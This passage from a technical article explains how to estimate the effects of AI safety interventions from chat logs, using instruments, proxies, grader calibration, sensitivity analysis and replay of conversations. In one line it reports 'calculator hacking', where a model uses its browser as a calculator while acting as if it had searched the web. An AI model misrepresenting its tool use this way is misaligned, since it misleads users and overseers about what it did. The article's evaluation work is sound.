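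Kennedy's estimator for a missing treatment requires a similar condition, but it also assumes that the recorded covariates account for all confounding, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden intent. An analyst with a complete record of the default can use the missing-data step alone to estimate uptake under each setting, and then calculate the Wald ratio.

Whether logging triggered by incidents meets the condition depends on what counts as an incident. If the trigger is the recorded harm grade, the condition is plausible. If it is a user complaint, people may complain because a filter blocked a harmless request, which makes the treatment record more likely to exist for treated conversations even when harm is the same. Sometimes the intervention itself creates the record. Suppose the log holds the status of every treated conversation but only one in ten untreated ones. The first stage then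 appears to be 21 points instead of 36, and the estimate is −1.69. Adjusting for harm hardly changes the estimate, because whether the treatment status is missing depends on the status itself. According to *Mediation analysis with the mediator and outcome missing not at random* (2022), the complier effect can sometimes be identified in such cases with further assumptions about why the records are missing.

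When a conversation's risk score is missing, the instrument can be missing too. *Paradoxes in instrumental variable studies with missing data and one-sided noncompliance* (2017) notes that missing instruments often occur in fuzzy regression discontinuity designs, together with a rule that cases below the threshold cannot get the treatment. Under this rule, every treated conversation must have been above the threshold, even if its score is missing. An analyst who uses this fact to fill in the missing values for treated conversations, but drops the untreated conversations with missing values, will overestimate uptake. If true uptake above the threshold is 50% and half of the scores are missing at random, the estimate would be 67%.

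### Taking the first stage from a second dataset

A service may keep harm grades in one system and detailed traces of the intervention in another, with no way to link the conversations. If both systems record the instrument, the analyst can take the change in harm from one and the change in uptake from the other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Two-Sample Instrumental Variable Analyses using Heterogeneous Samples*, show what this ratio estimates:

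two-sample ratio = complier effect in the harm data × (share of compliers in the harm data / share of compliers in the uptake data).

If the traces came from business customers, among whom the default raised uptake by 45 points, the estimate for the chat service would be −0.36 / 0.45 = −0.8 instead of −1.0. The estimate has the right sign when the instrument has two values and monotonicity holds in both datasets. Its size is correct only if both datasets have the same share of compliers, which the analyst can't check because the harm data don't record uptake. The most convincing second dataset is therefore a random sample of the same traffic over the same days, with full tracing switched on.

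An instrument with many values, such as a risk score, is riskier. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a straight line through a curved relation slopes upward in one dataset and downward in the other, so the estimate has the wrong sign. With two samples, weak instruments also bias the estimate towards zero, rather than towards the confounded comparison as they do with one sample.

For a staged release, *Instrumented Difference-in-Differences* (2020) applies the same division to changes over time. The numerator is the difference between groups in how much the outcome changed, and the denominator is the difference in how much exposure changed. The paper's motivating case is smoking and lung cancer deaths 35 years later, where following the same people for that long is infeasible. The petition site's internal data on tool use in each country could provide the denominator that Corpus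 and colleagues lacked.

An analyst can estimate the effect even without the instrument's value for each conversation. *Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effect by Data Combination* (Shinoda and Hoshino, 2021) uses two regimes in which the instrument is on at different rates. Suppose the chat service turned the default on for 10% of conversations in one week and 90% in the next, and kept only weekly totals. Harm would fall from 2.124% to 1.836%, and uptake would rise from 23.6% to 52.4%. Both differences are 0.8 times their usual size, so the ratio is still −1.0.

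This works only if the two weeks have the same mix of conversations. The week acts as the instrument, so it has all the weaknesses of a release by date. Shinoda and Hoshino point out that randomly splitting the population and running both regimes at once removes this concern. A developer who can do that should record the split.

### Graders that err differently with and without the intervention

The grader's errors matter most when the intervention changes them. A filter stops the most obvious harmful outputs, so the grader tends to miss more of those that remain. The problem is worse if the filter and the grader share a classifier. At the extreme, the filter removes everything the grader can recognise, and measured harm falls to zero even if harmful outputs still get through.

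Suppose the grader catches 90% of harmful outputs without the intervention and 60% with it, and raises no false alarms. If the chat service's true rate of harmful outputs falls from 2.8% to 1.4%, the measured rate falls from 2.52% to 0.84%, a drop of 1.68 points instead of 1.4. A valid instrument doesn't correct this error, because the intervention itself changes the measurement. The Wald ratio would be −1.2 instead of −1.0. If the intervention made harmful outputs harder to spot without preventing any, the measured rate would still fall from 2.52% to 1.68%.

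False alarms can reverse the sign of the estimated effect. A safer model may explain why a request is dangerous, and a crude grader may flag the explanation. If the intervention halved true harm and the grader caught every harmful output, but the false alarm rate was 0.5% without the intervention and 2% with it, measured harm would rise from 3.29% to 3.37%. Small changes in the false alarm rate matter this much because harm is rare.

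### What a human-labelled sample can correct

If people label a sample of the graded outputs, the analyst can estimate the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs it leaves alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a calibration set to correct the rate that a language model reports when it acts as grader. The correction is the Rogan-Gladen formula:

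true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With no false alarms, dividing each rate in the example by its sensitivity gives the true rates, 2.52 / 0.9 = 2.8% and 0.84 / 0.6 = 1.4%. This correction requires separate labels for outputs with and without the intervention. An analyst who used the 90% sensitivity for both would get 2.8% and 0.93%, a fall of 1.87 points, which is further from the true fall of 1.4 points than the uncorrected 1.68.

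*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this in real data. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a third model, Mistral Large, graded their answers and scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared calibration of the grader widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Calibrating the grader separately for each model gave a difference close to zero, with an interval of more than 50 points on either side, because the grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers.

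Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, and the difference between models. A difference far from zero is good evidence against using one calibration for both models, but a small difference is only weak evidence for it. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the interval for the difference in grader quality included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

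A method called PPI++ was generally more reliable in these tests. It starts from the average human label for a model's outputs, then adjusts it using the difference between the grader's scores in the full data and in the labelled sample, with less weight given to a poor grader. For biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true lead of 4.8.

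Jiang and Ding show that an instrumental variable estimate requires the grader's error rates for each setting of the instrument, rather than for each intervention status. In the chat service, the grader would catch 81% of harmful outputs with the default off and 73% with it on. Correcting the two harm rates with these figures restores the Wald ratio to −1.0. The developer can therefore estimate the error rates from one labelled sample for each setting of the default, even if the log doesn't record which conversations received the intervention.

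The rarer the harm, the more conversations need labelling. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 7 points takes about 190 harmful outputs, and finding that many means labelling some 13,400 randomly chosen conversations that had the intervention. Labelling only flagged outputs would take less work but wouldn't show how much harm the grader misses. A better plan is to label a larger share of the outputs that scored just below the grader's threshold and a small random share of the rest, then weight each label by the inverse of that output's chance of selection.

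The labels may be wrong, since even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI often disagreed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibration against imperfect labels measures the grader's agreement with the labeller, not the grader's accuracy. An analyst who knows the labellers' error rates can correct for them if labeller and grader errors are independent among outputs with the same true status. Independence is unlikely when a request uses coded language, because the labeller and the grader may both miss it. Labellers may also recognise the safer version by its style and judge it more leniently, so their error rates need to be checked separately with and without the intervention too.

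## How can one check the assumptions, and how have such estimates fared against experiments?

The assumptions behind instruments and proxies concern things the log doesn't record, such as users' intent, but each has consequences that can be checked against the log. If any check fails, at least one assumption is false. The assumptions may be false even if every check passes, because different hidden causes can produce exactly the same log.

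### Group sizes, balance and earlier periods

If the chat service turns the default on in a random half of conversations, the two halves should be about the same size. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one in ten risky conversations moves to another service when the default is on. The log then holds 50,000 conversations with the default off and 49,000 with it on. A fair split would produce a gap at least that large about once in 700 times. Online experimenters call such an imbalance a sample ratio mismatch. It is a reason to distrust the estimate, but it doesn't show whether users left or the log lost some records.

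Traits recorded before assignment should also be similar in the two groups. In the staged release in which 27% of conversations were risky in one region and 20% in the other, the weaker classifier flag would fire on 23.5% of conversations in the first region and 20% in the second. With 50,000 conversations in each region, that difference is about 13 standard errors, so the analyst would know region is not a valid instrument.

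Passing a balance check is less informative. A difference of half a percentage point in the flag is only two standard errors in a log of this size, but it could reflect a one-point difference in the share of risky conversations. If the group with the default on had the extra risky conversations, the estimate would move from −1.0 to −0.85 points. In much larger logs, even trivial imbalances become statistically significant. Working out how far an imbalance could move the estimate is therefore better than relying on a p-value.

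The analyst can also compare harm rates before the rollout between groups that later got different defaults. In the regional example, these rates would have been 3.43% and 2.80%, another sign that the regions differ. This check exposes lasting differences between groups, but not something that changed at the same time as the default, such as a new system prompt.

### Outcomes and groups that the intervention cannot change

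The filter's default setting should not affect harm in a product that has no filter. If it does, the default may be affecting users other than through the filter, for instance through a notice that discourages misuse in every product. But if blocked users take their requests to the unfiltered product, the resulting rise in harm there could hide the notice's effect.

A cleaner check uses conversations whose treatment the default cannot change. For example, a chat service might have business customers whose contracts require the filter at all times. If the default changes and harm in their conversations changes as a result, the effect must come by a route other than the filter being switched on or off. The Alibaba researchers tried something similar with agents who never used their AI assistant, but those agents had chosen not to use it.

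The check needs a lot of data. With 5,000 such conversations on each setting and a harm rate of 1.4%, the 95% interval for the direct effect would extend about 0.46 percentage points either side of the estimate, which is more than the default's whole effect in the example (0.36 points). Narrowing the interval to 0.1 points either side would take about 110,000 conversations per setting. The result would apply to other users only if they react to the default as business customers do.

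### Inequalities that a valid instrument must satisfy

Independence, exclusion and monotonicity together restrict how the default can change the log. Turning it on moves compliers into treatment and moves nobody out. The share of conversations that are both treated and harmful therefore cannot fall, and neither can the share that are treated and harmless. The two untreated shares cannot rise. The chat service satisfies all four inequalities:

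| Recorded combination | Default off | Default on | What validity requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, harmful | 0.64% | 1.00% | No fall |
| Treated, harmless | 19.36% | 55.00% | No fall |
| Untreated, harmful | 1.52% | 0.80% | No rise |
| Untreated, harmless | 78.48% | 43.20% | No rise |

Słoczyński and colleagues explain that if the instrument is valid, each change measures the share of conversations that are compliers with that outcome, so it cannot be negative. They applied tests of this kind to three economic studies and clearly rejected the instrument in one.

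They also warn that passing means little when the first stage is strong. Suppose the chat service had bundled the default with a prompt change that cut harm by a third in every conversation where the default was on. The share that is treated and harmful would be 0.67% instead of 1.00%, still above 0.64%, so the instrument would pass. But the estimate would be −2.67 points instead of −1.0. If the prompt change had raised harm by 90%, the instrument would also pass, and the estimate would be +3.5 points.

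Violations can also occur only in some groups and not show up in the pooled data. *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (2021) develops a test for instruments that are valid only among cases with the same covariates. A simpler check is whether the first stage has the same sign in every group. If a new version of a router treats more conversations in English but fewer in Hindi, monotonicity is false.

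When monotonicity fails, the usual estimate can have the wrong sign. In an example by Słoczyński and colleagues, 20% of one group are compliers with an effect of 1, and 10% of a second group of equal size are defiers with an effect of 4. The usual estimate is −2, although the treatment has a positive effect on everyone who responds to the instrument. Two-stage least squares with a separate first stage for each group gives 1.6, because squaring the first stage makes every weight positive. In real data on pretrial detention, where monotonicity is doubtful, using separate first stages reduced the estimated increase in time spent in prison from 666 days to 130. Correcting for the bias from many weak instruments reduced it further, to between 51 and 56 days, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

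Analysts can also test whether they have entered the covariates in the wrong form. The RESET test predicts the instrument from the covariates, then checks whether adding powers of the prediction improves the fit. If it does, the original form missed part of how the instrument varies with the covariates. Słoczyński and colleagues applied the test to a study of whether American workers in employers' 401(k) pension plans are more likely to also hold an individual retirement account. The original estimate was an increase of 2.7 percentage points, but the test decisively rejected the form of the covariates. With a more flexible form, the test no longer rejected, and the estimate fell to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

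### When two instruments disagree

A standard test compares the estimates from two instruments and rejects the hypothesis that both are valid if the estimates differ too much. The test is sound if the intervention has the same effect on everyone. Otherwise, two valid instruments can give different estimates because they have different compliers. In the chat service, the random default gives an estimate of −1.0 points, while a classifier cutoff at which half of the conversations are risky gives −2.75.

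The analyst can look for signs that the mix of compliers explains the gap between the two estimates. Among compliers with the default, the harm rate is 2.0% without the intervention and 1.0% with it. Among compliers at the cutoff, the rates are 5.5% and 2.75%. The intervention halves harm in both groups, so a difference in baseline risk could explain the gap. If harm had halved for one instrument and doubled for the other, an invalid instrument would be a more likely explanation.

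Agreement between estimates from different instruments is reassuring only if the instruments would fail for different reasons. Two random defaults that both come with the same warning notice could produce the same wrong estimate.

### What the log can reveal about proxies

Because weak proxies make the bridge calculation unstable, the analyst should first check how much W differs between the two values of V within each treatment group. In the group without the intervention, the difference is about 31 standard errors for the chat service's original proxies but only 1.7 for the weak proxies described earlier. The analyst should not estimate an effect from the weak proxies. A strong association doesn't prove that proxies are valid, so the method for text proxies also sets an upper limit on their odds ratio.

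Estimated harm rates below 0% or above 100% are another warning, though noise alone can produce them. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls* that such estimates can occur when the outcome is rare.

Completeness is harder to check. In the earlier case, risky conversations come from careless and determined users, whom V and W do not distinguish. Suppose uptake is the same but the intervention has no effect on either kind of user, so that with or without it, harm occurs in 4.75% of careless users' conversations and 11.75% of determined users' conversations.

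Risky conversations as a whole would still have harm rates of 5% with the intervention and 10% without it, so every count in the log would match the original example and the proxy estimate would still be −1.4 points. But the true average effect would be −0.4 points, all of it from ordinary conversations. No test that uses only this log could distinguish the two situations.

*Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) cites a proof by Canay and colleagues that completeness is generally untestable without further restrictions. One exception is a rank test for variables with a few categories. Applied to proxies, such a test can set a minimum number of kinds of intent. Suppose V and W have three values each. If there were only two kinds of intent, the distribution of W at each value of V would be a mixture of the same two distributions. If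 the data do not fit this pattern, there must be at least three kinds, provided that only intent links V and W. But the test cannot rule out a further kind that the proxies fail to distinguish.

Extra values of V also allow a check on the bridge. If W is yes-or-no and V has three values, the analyst can plot harm against the share with W = 1 for each value of V, separately for each treatment group. The three points in each group should lie on one line. If they don't, either a proxy condition is false or intent has more kinds than the bridge can handle. This check needs at least three values of V because a line can always be drawn through two points.

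### How large a direct effect would overturn the result?

When an assumption is doubtful and no check can settle it, the analyst can do a sensitivity analysis, which means recomputing the interval assuming violations of different sizes. The size at which the conclusion fails is called the breakdown point.

Exclusion fails if the default changes harm directly. If that direct change is γ points, the bias formula gives a complier effect of (−0.36 − γ) / 0.36. The table allows γ to take any value between minus and plus a stated limit.

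| Largest direct effect allowed, points | Range of estimates, points | Range with 95% sampling error, points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| 0.10 | −1.28 to −0.72 | −1.8 to −0.2 |
| 0.19 | −1.53 to −0.47 | −2.0 to 0.0 |
| 0.36 | −2.0 to 0.0 | −2.5 to +0.5 |

The conclusion that the intervention reduces harm among compliers fails if the direct effect reaches 0.19 points, about 9% of the harm rate with the default off. A developer can judge whether a notice or a prompt change could plausibly have prevented one harmful output in eleven.

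Duarte (2026), in *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions*, measures violations by the share of cases in which an assumption fails. The method computes the range of effects compatible with the data when, for example, at most 1% of cases are defiers. He applied it to an experiment with 229,435 American voters, some of whom received a mailing saying that their turnout would be reported to their neighbours. With the mailing as the instrument, voting in a 2006 primary raised the chance of voting in a later election by 12.4 percentage points among compliers. The data no longer determine the sign of this effect if 1.01% of voters may be defiers, or if the mailing may directly affect later voting for 1.01% of them. Allowing for sampling error lowers the threshold to 0.65%.

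These low thresholds describe the worst case. A 1.01% share of defiers would cancel the effect only if voting in the primary stopped every one of them from voting later. In the chat service, the equivalent threshold is 0.36% of conversations, and the intervention would have to create harm in every defier's conversation. If it raised harm among defiers by 5 percentage points, they would have to make up 7.2% of conversations to cancel the effect.

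For rare harms, a threshold expressed as a share of all cases will be small. Even if turning the default on eliminated harm completely, the threshold could not exceed the original harm rate of 2.16%. Comparing the 0.36% with that rate is more useful, and means that exclusion would have to fail in a number of conversations equal to a sixth of the harmful ones.

### Breakdown when assignment is not quite random

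*Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (Picchetti, 2025) keeps exclusion and monotonicity but relaxes independence. Suppose the default is on for half of all conversations. Under independence, it is also on for half of those that would turn harmful under a given setting. Picchetti lets this share differ from the overall share by at most c, and applies the same limit to conversations that would stay harmless.

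Write q for the share of conversations on a setting and p for their recorded harm rate. By Bayes' rule, the harm rate if every conversation had that setting is

p × q / P(on that setting | would be harmful under it).

The denominator lies between q − c and q + c. Together with the same argument for harmless conversations and the limits that hold without any assumption about independence, this gives

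lower bound = max{ pq/(q + c), (pq − c)/(q − c), pq }

upper bound = min{ pq/(q − c), (pq + c)/(q + c), pq + 1 − q },

provided that c is smaller than q. For a rare harm and a small c, the first term in each line is the one that counts. The conclusion that the default lowers harm fails when the upper bound with the default on reaches the lower bound with it off. With equal groups and harm rates p₁ and p₀, this happens at

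c = (p₀ − p₁) / (2(p₀ + p₁)) = (2.16 − 1.80) / (2 × 3.96) = 0.045.

The sign would therefore still be right if the default were on for anywhere between 45.5% and 54.5% of the conversations that would turn harmful. Allowing for sampling error reduces the breakdown point to about 0.027. The staged release with 27% and 20% risky conversations has a c of about 0.046, which is just over the breakdown point even without that allowance, so an imbalance of that size could create or hide the whole effect.

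The breakdown point for the sign of the complier effect is the same, because dividing by a positive first stage doesn't change the sign. A claim about the effect's size is more fragile and also depends on whether the default is related to potential uptake. The claim that the complier effect is at least half a point fails at c = 0.023 if only harm is related to the default, and at 0.021 if uptake may be equally related to it. Picchetti calls the set of such pairs of limits, one for harm and one for uptake, the breakdown frontier.

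His application uses the same-sex instrument for family size, with 1980 census data on married American mothers aged 21 to 35. When the first two children were the same sex, the share of mothers with a third child rose by about 6 points and the share in paid work fell by 0.8 points. The implied effect of a third child on compliers' employment is −13.2 points. The conclusion that a third child reduces employment fails at c = 0.004, a value not statistically distinguishable from zero.

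To judge whether a violation of 0.004 is plausible, Picchetti measured how far each recorded covariate shifted the probability of the instrument. The largest shift was 0.011, almost three times the breakdown point, and he concludes that the result is highly sensitive. That follows from the arithmetic, but a child's sex is close to random, so the actual violation may be smaller than 0.004. The same breakdown point would be much more worrying if a developer had chosen the order of a release.

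### Sensitivity analysis for proxies

The same approach works for proxies. Suppose V adds δ points to the chance of harm in every conversation where it equals 1, whatever the user's intent. The analyst subtracts δ from the harm rates of the groups with V = 1 and solves for the bridges again. In the chat service, the estimate becomes

−1.40 + 0.65δ.

It reaches zero at δ = 2.16 points. Among conversations without the intervention, those with V = 1 have a harm rate only 2.11 points higher than the others. V would have to cause slightly more than this entire difference for the conclusion to fail, so this violation is not much of a threat. The estimate is more vulnerable if the intervention affects W. As shown earlier, the sign becomes wrong once the intervention cuts the rate of W by about 42%.

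*A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) develops such corrections for linear models in which W may affect the treatment and the treatment-side proxy may affect the outcome. In simulations with 5,000 cases, the corrected estimates recovered the true effects when the researchers supplied the correct size of each violation. In practice nobody knows that size, so the analyst has to report results for a range of sizes. *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* (2022) also examines linear models in which completeness fails.

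### Comparing an instrument with proxies

In the chat service, a valid instrument gives −1.0 points and valid proxies give −1.4, because the instrument's estimate covers only compliers. An analyst can make the two comparable by applying the bridges to compliers. The difference between the two bridges is

h(W, 1) − h(W, 0) = 0.4 − 9W.

W equals 1 in 20% of all conversations, which gives an estimated effect of 0.4 − 9 × 0.20 = −1.4. Among compliers the share is 15.6%, which gives 0.4 − 9 × 0.156 = −1.0, the same as the Wald ratio. This comparison assumes that compliers respond to the intervention like other users with the same intent. If the complier estimate and the Wald ratio differed by more than sampling error, that assumption or one of the methods' conditions would be false, or the log would contain errors. The test is not very powerful here because the interval for the Wald ratio runs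 from −1.5 to −0.5.

Agreement between the methods is weak support if they share a flaw. Suppose the intervention does nothing, but a prompt change that came with the default lowers harm by 0.1 points. With the default as the instrument, the estimate is −0.28 points. If the analyst also uses the default as V, the proxy estimate is −1.23. Both estimates make the intervention look beneficial, although the prompt change caused the reduction in harm.

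Huang and McCartan (2025), in *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference*, derive this dependence for linear models. If the instrument is also used as the treatment-side proxy, its direct effect on the outcome biases both methods. Stronger hidden confounding also increases the bias from some other violations. For example, if the instrument is related to the confounder, the resulting bias is proportional to the confounder's effect on the outcome.

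They illustrate this with data on surveillance and protest in communist Poland. The treatment is the number of secret police officers in a municipality, and the outcome is individual protest, which the original study measured indirectly through refusals to work on Saturdays. The instrument, which also serves as the treatment-side proxy, is the number of local priests who secretly worked with the police. The outcome-side proxy is former Russian occupation. All three methods estimate that surveillance reduced protest. The estimated change in protest for a one-standard-deviation increase in surveillance is −0.30 standard deviations with covariate adjustment, −0.81 with the instrument and −0.63 with the proxies.

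For each method, Huang and McCartan calculate the smallest violation that could bring the estimate to zero, measured by the share of the remaining variation it explains. This share is 33% for covariate adjustment, 1.7% for the instrument and 1.1% for the proxies. They advise caution about the last two estimates but stress that the figures do not show which estimate has the least bias. The percentages also measure violations of different assumptions, and a hidden confounder that explains 33% of the variation may be more or less likely than a direct effect that explains 1.7%.

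To help with this judgement, they calculate how large the violations would be if the hidden confounder were as strong as each recorded covariate. For the instrument, the violation is always between 9% and 10%, well above 1.7%. But this figure hardly varies between covariates, even though some are much stronger confounders than others, so it probably reflects mostly the association between priests and protest that remains when surveillance is held fixed. A strong hidden confounder could produce this association even if the instrument were valid, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the instrument than it appears.

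### Twitter's four comparisons

Experiments provide a more direct test. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) compares randomised experiments at Twitter with studies of users who chose their own settings. Each of the four comparisons involved millions of users. Twitter withheld the feature from a random control group and gave it to the other users by default. Between 1% and 10% of those other users opted out.

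For the experimental estimate, the researchers compared the two random groups and divided the difference by the share of users who kept the feature. For the observational estimates, they ignored the control group and compared users who kept the feature with users who opted out. They used four methods: a plain difference in means, matching on three covariates, regression with all twelve covariates, and weighting with all twelve. The covariates included account age, numbers of tweets and followers, privacy settings, and whether Twitter had restricted the account.

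| Feature | Outcome | Effect in the experiment | Effect in the observational estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised push notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Personalised emails | Minutes on Twitter | Increase | Decrease |
| Personalised timeline | Minutes on the timeline | Increase | Decrease |
| Filter for low-quality notifications | Blocks of strangers who mention the user | Decrease | Decrease, 2.5 to 5 times too large |

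Adjustment didn't correct the sign in any of the first three cases. Weighting had made the recorded covariates similar in the two groups, with nearly all standardised differences below 0.1, a common threshold for good balance. The failure therefore shows that balance on recorded traits is weak evidence of balance on unrecorded ones. Milli and colleagues suggest that people who opt out may be unusually active users or may enjoy Twitter more without personalisation.

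The quality filter is the closest of the four to a safety intervention. People who turned it off blocked strangers more often than a random sample of users would have, perhaps because they received more unwanted messages in the first place. An analyst without the experiment would have got the direction of the effect right but greatly overestimated the benefit.

The experimental results are a strong benchmark, because so few users opted out that dividing by the share who kept the feature barely changed them. The timeline comparison is less reliable because it included only people who visited Twitter and used one type of timeline throughout the period, and both behaviours could depend on the group they were in. The covariates were also fairly crude. They omitted the time people had spent on Twitter before the study, and the feature could have affected some of them, such as the number of tweets.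 Better covariates might have given more accurate estimates.

These comparisons tested only adjustment for recorded covariates. Random assignment was used as an instrument, but only to produce the experimental benchmark. The results are a strong argument against comparing users who chose different settings, and they show why a developer might want another method. They don't show that instruments such as outages, or proxies such as earlier flags, would have come closer to the benchmark.

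### Tests of proxy estimates against known answers

Most evidence on the accuracy of proxy estimates comes from simulations or from real data with invented parts. On Jung's three benchmarks, swapping the proxies' roles made the errors of proximal two-stage least squares 7 to 16 times as large. An analyst of a real log cannot detect such a mistake by comparing the estimate with a known answer.

Song and colleagues used proxies to estimate how many participants in a trial of cabotegravir, an injection that prevents HIV, would have caught HIV on placebo. A placebo group could have measured this, but the trial compared the injection only with daily pills, so they used data from the placebo group of another trial. The hidden difference between the two trials was the risk of transmission where participants lived. A gonorrhoea or chlamydia infection at the start of the trial served as W, and region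 as V.

They found clear evidence that cabotegravir is better than placebo, but the main trial had no placebo group, so nobody can check the estimated infection rate. The conclusion is also a weak test of the method, because even the unadjusted difference was large. Over one year, 0.41% of people on cabotegravir caught HIV, compared with 2.98% of the other trial's placebo group. Region is a questionable choice of V, since it must affect infection only through the hidden risk and the recorded covariates.

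Researchers could test the proxy method properly on data like Twitter's by setting aside the control group, estimating the effect from proxies among users who kept or rejected the feature, and comparing that estimate with the experimental result. No published study appears to have used instruments or proxies to measure a safety intervention in language-model logs, so there is no such estimate to compare with an experiment.

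## What do replay and a small randomised holdout add?

Replay can solve the problem of hidden intent, but only for a model's next response. The analyst takes a logged conversation up to one of the user's messages, generates the next response with and without the intervention, and grades both responses. Each conversation supplies both potential outcomes, so it no longer matters why the original conversation did or did not receive the intervention.

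In the chat service, replaying all 100,000 conversations would give harm rates of about 2.8% without the intervention and 1.4% with it. The estimated effect would be −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.52 to −1.28. That interval is half as wide as the one from the two proxies, and replay requires neither proxies nor an instrument.

To replay a rollout, the analyst needs everything the model read, such as the system prompt, memory and search results. Replay works for filters, prompts and models because they act on a given input. It cannot measure the effect of warnings or account suspensions, which work by changing what people do next.

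People also react to ordinary filters. If everyone who doesn't get a harmful answer tries once more, replay measures the filter's effect on the first attempt but not on the second.

### OpenAI's test of replay

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether replay can predict how a new model will behave after release. They sampled user messages from ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removed everything after each message, and generated the next response with the new model. They then searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and used fixed grader prompts to estimate how common each known kind would be. After the release, they applied the same graders to real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

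For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay gave the right direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the test set's six failures were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the test prompts, so the test could not show any change. Much of replay's advantage therefore came from this one rare behaviour. Without it, replay would have been right in 9 of 10 cases and the test set in 7 of 10.

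Replay was less accurate about the size of the rates. Its predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model was about as accurate on average. Replay was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories overall, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

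Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer prediction.

Williams and colleagues split such errors into two parts. They measured the error from the replay environment by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and comparing the result with its real behaviour. To measure the error from changes in what users asked, they compared GPT-5.4's replayed responses to its own conversations with its replayed responses to GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the environment error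 arose mainly because their replay system differed from the one behind ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed.

A developer should therefore regenerate both responses in the same environment, rather than compare a new response with the logged one. Suppose the replay environment halves every harm rate. Replaying the chat service with the intervention off and on would give 1.4% and 0.7%, which still shows that the intervention halves harm. Comparing the replayed 0.7% with the real rate of 2.8% from before the rollout would wrongly suggest that it prevents three-quarters of harm. Using the same environment helps only if it affects both settings equally, which is doubtful for behaviour that depends on tools.

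Replaying the same conversations under both settings also avoids the drift in harm rates mentioned earlier. In OpenAI's data, the median change within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, although the largest changes were greater between deployments than within them. OpenAI's updates during a deployment may explain some of the variation within it.

Some selection remains with replay. The ChatGPT part of the study left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If people with harmful intent prefer these options, the estimates miss them. Replay also misses very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

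Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A second model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, at first mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. The result is encouraging for coding, where a developer can restore the old files, but less so for agents that deal with other people.

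OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replay as a complement to the company's other pre-release checks. That role seems right, given how far off some of the predicted rates were.

### A replay of moderation settings

A filter can check the user's request, the model's response, or both. An ordinary log is a poor guide to this choice, because it holds no response to the requests that an input filter blocked. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of traffic to compare filtering both with filtering only the response. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

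| | Filter on request and response | Filter on response only |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 224 (0.149%) | 172 (0.114%) |
| of which safe requests | 178 | 140 |
| Harmful responses shown | 118 | 120 |

Dropping the input filter would let through 52 more conversations, 38 of them with safe requests, and show users about two more harmful responses. On a benchmark of 1,250 prompts, an unusually large share of them harmful, the same change raised the share of conversations with a harmful response from 0.96% to 2.40%. A developer who relied on the benchmark alone would expect 2.5 times as much harm, but in the replay harm rose by about 2%.

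The replay is weaker evidence on harm than on blocking. Privacy rules prevented people from reading the conversations, so an automatic grader supplied every harm label. If the grader and the response filter miss the same coded requests, the true increase could be larger. The comparison also leaves out what users do after being blocked.

### Adding a small experiment

If harm means that a response breaks a written policy, replay and an accurate grader are enough to measure the effect on the next response. Some outcomes, such as a rating or what the user does with a response, also depend on the user. Replay can produce the response but not the user's reaction to it, and the logged reactions come from users who chose their own settings.

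Jin and Syrgkanis prove that replay and a small randomised experiment together identify the effect on such outcomes. Let X be the context, meaning everything the model reads, D the setting, M the response and Y the outcome. Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment among users who had context x and received response m. The theorem is that the average outcome if everyone had setting d equals

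E over contexts X of { E over responses M replayed with setting d of r(X, M) }.

The proof has four steps:

1. Chance determines the setting in the experiment, so among users with the same context, the setting is unrelated to the hidden user state U. The response depends only on the context, the setting and the model's own randomness, so it is unrelated to U as well. The users who received response m are therefore typical of users in that context, and r(x, m) is an unbiased score for it.
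2. If users would react to the same response in the same way after a full release, r(x, m) also applies after the release.
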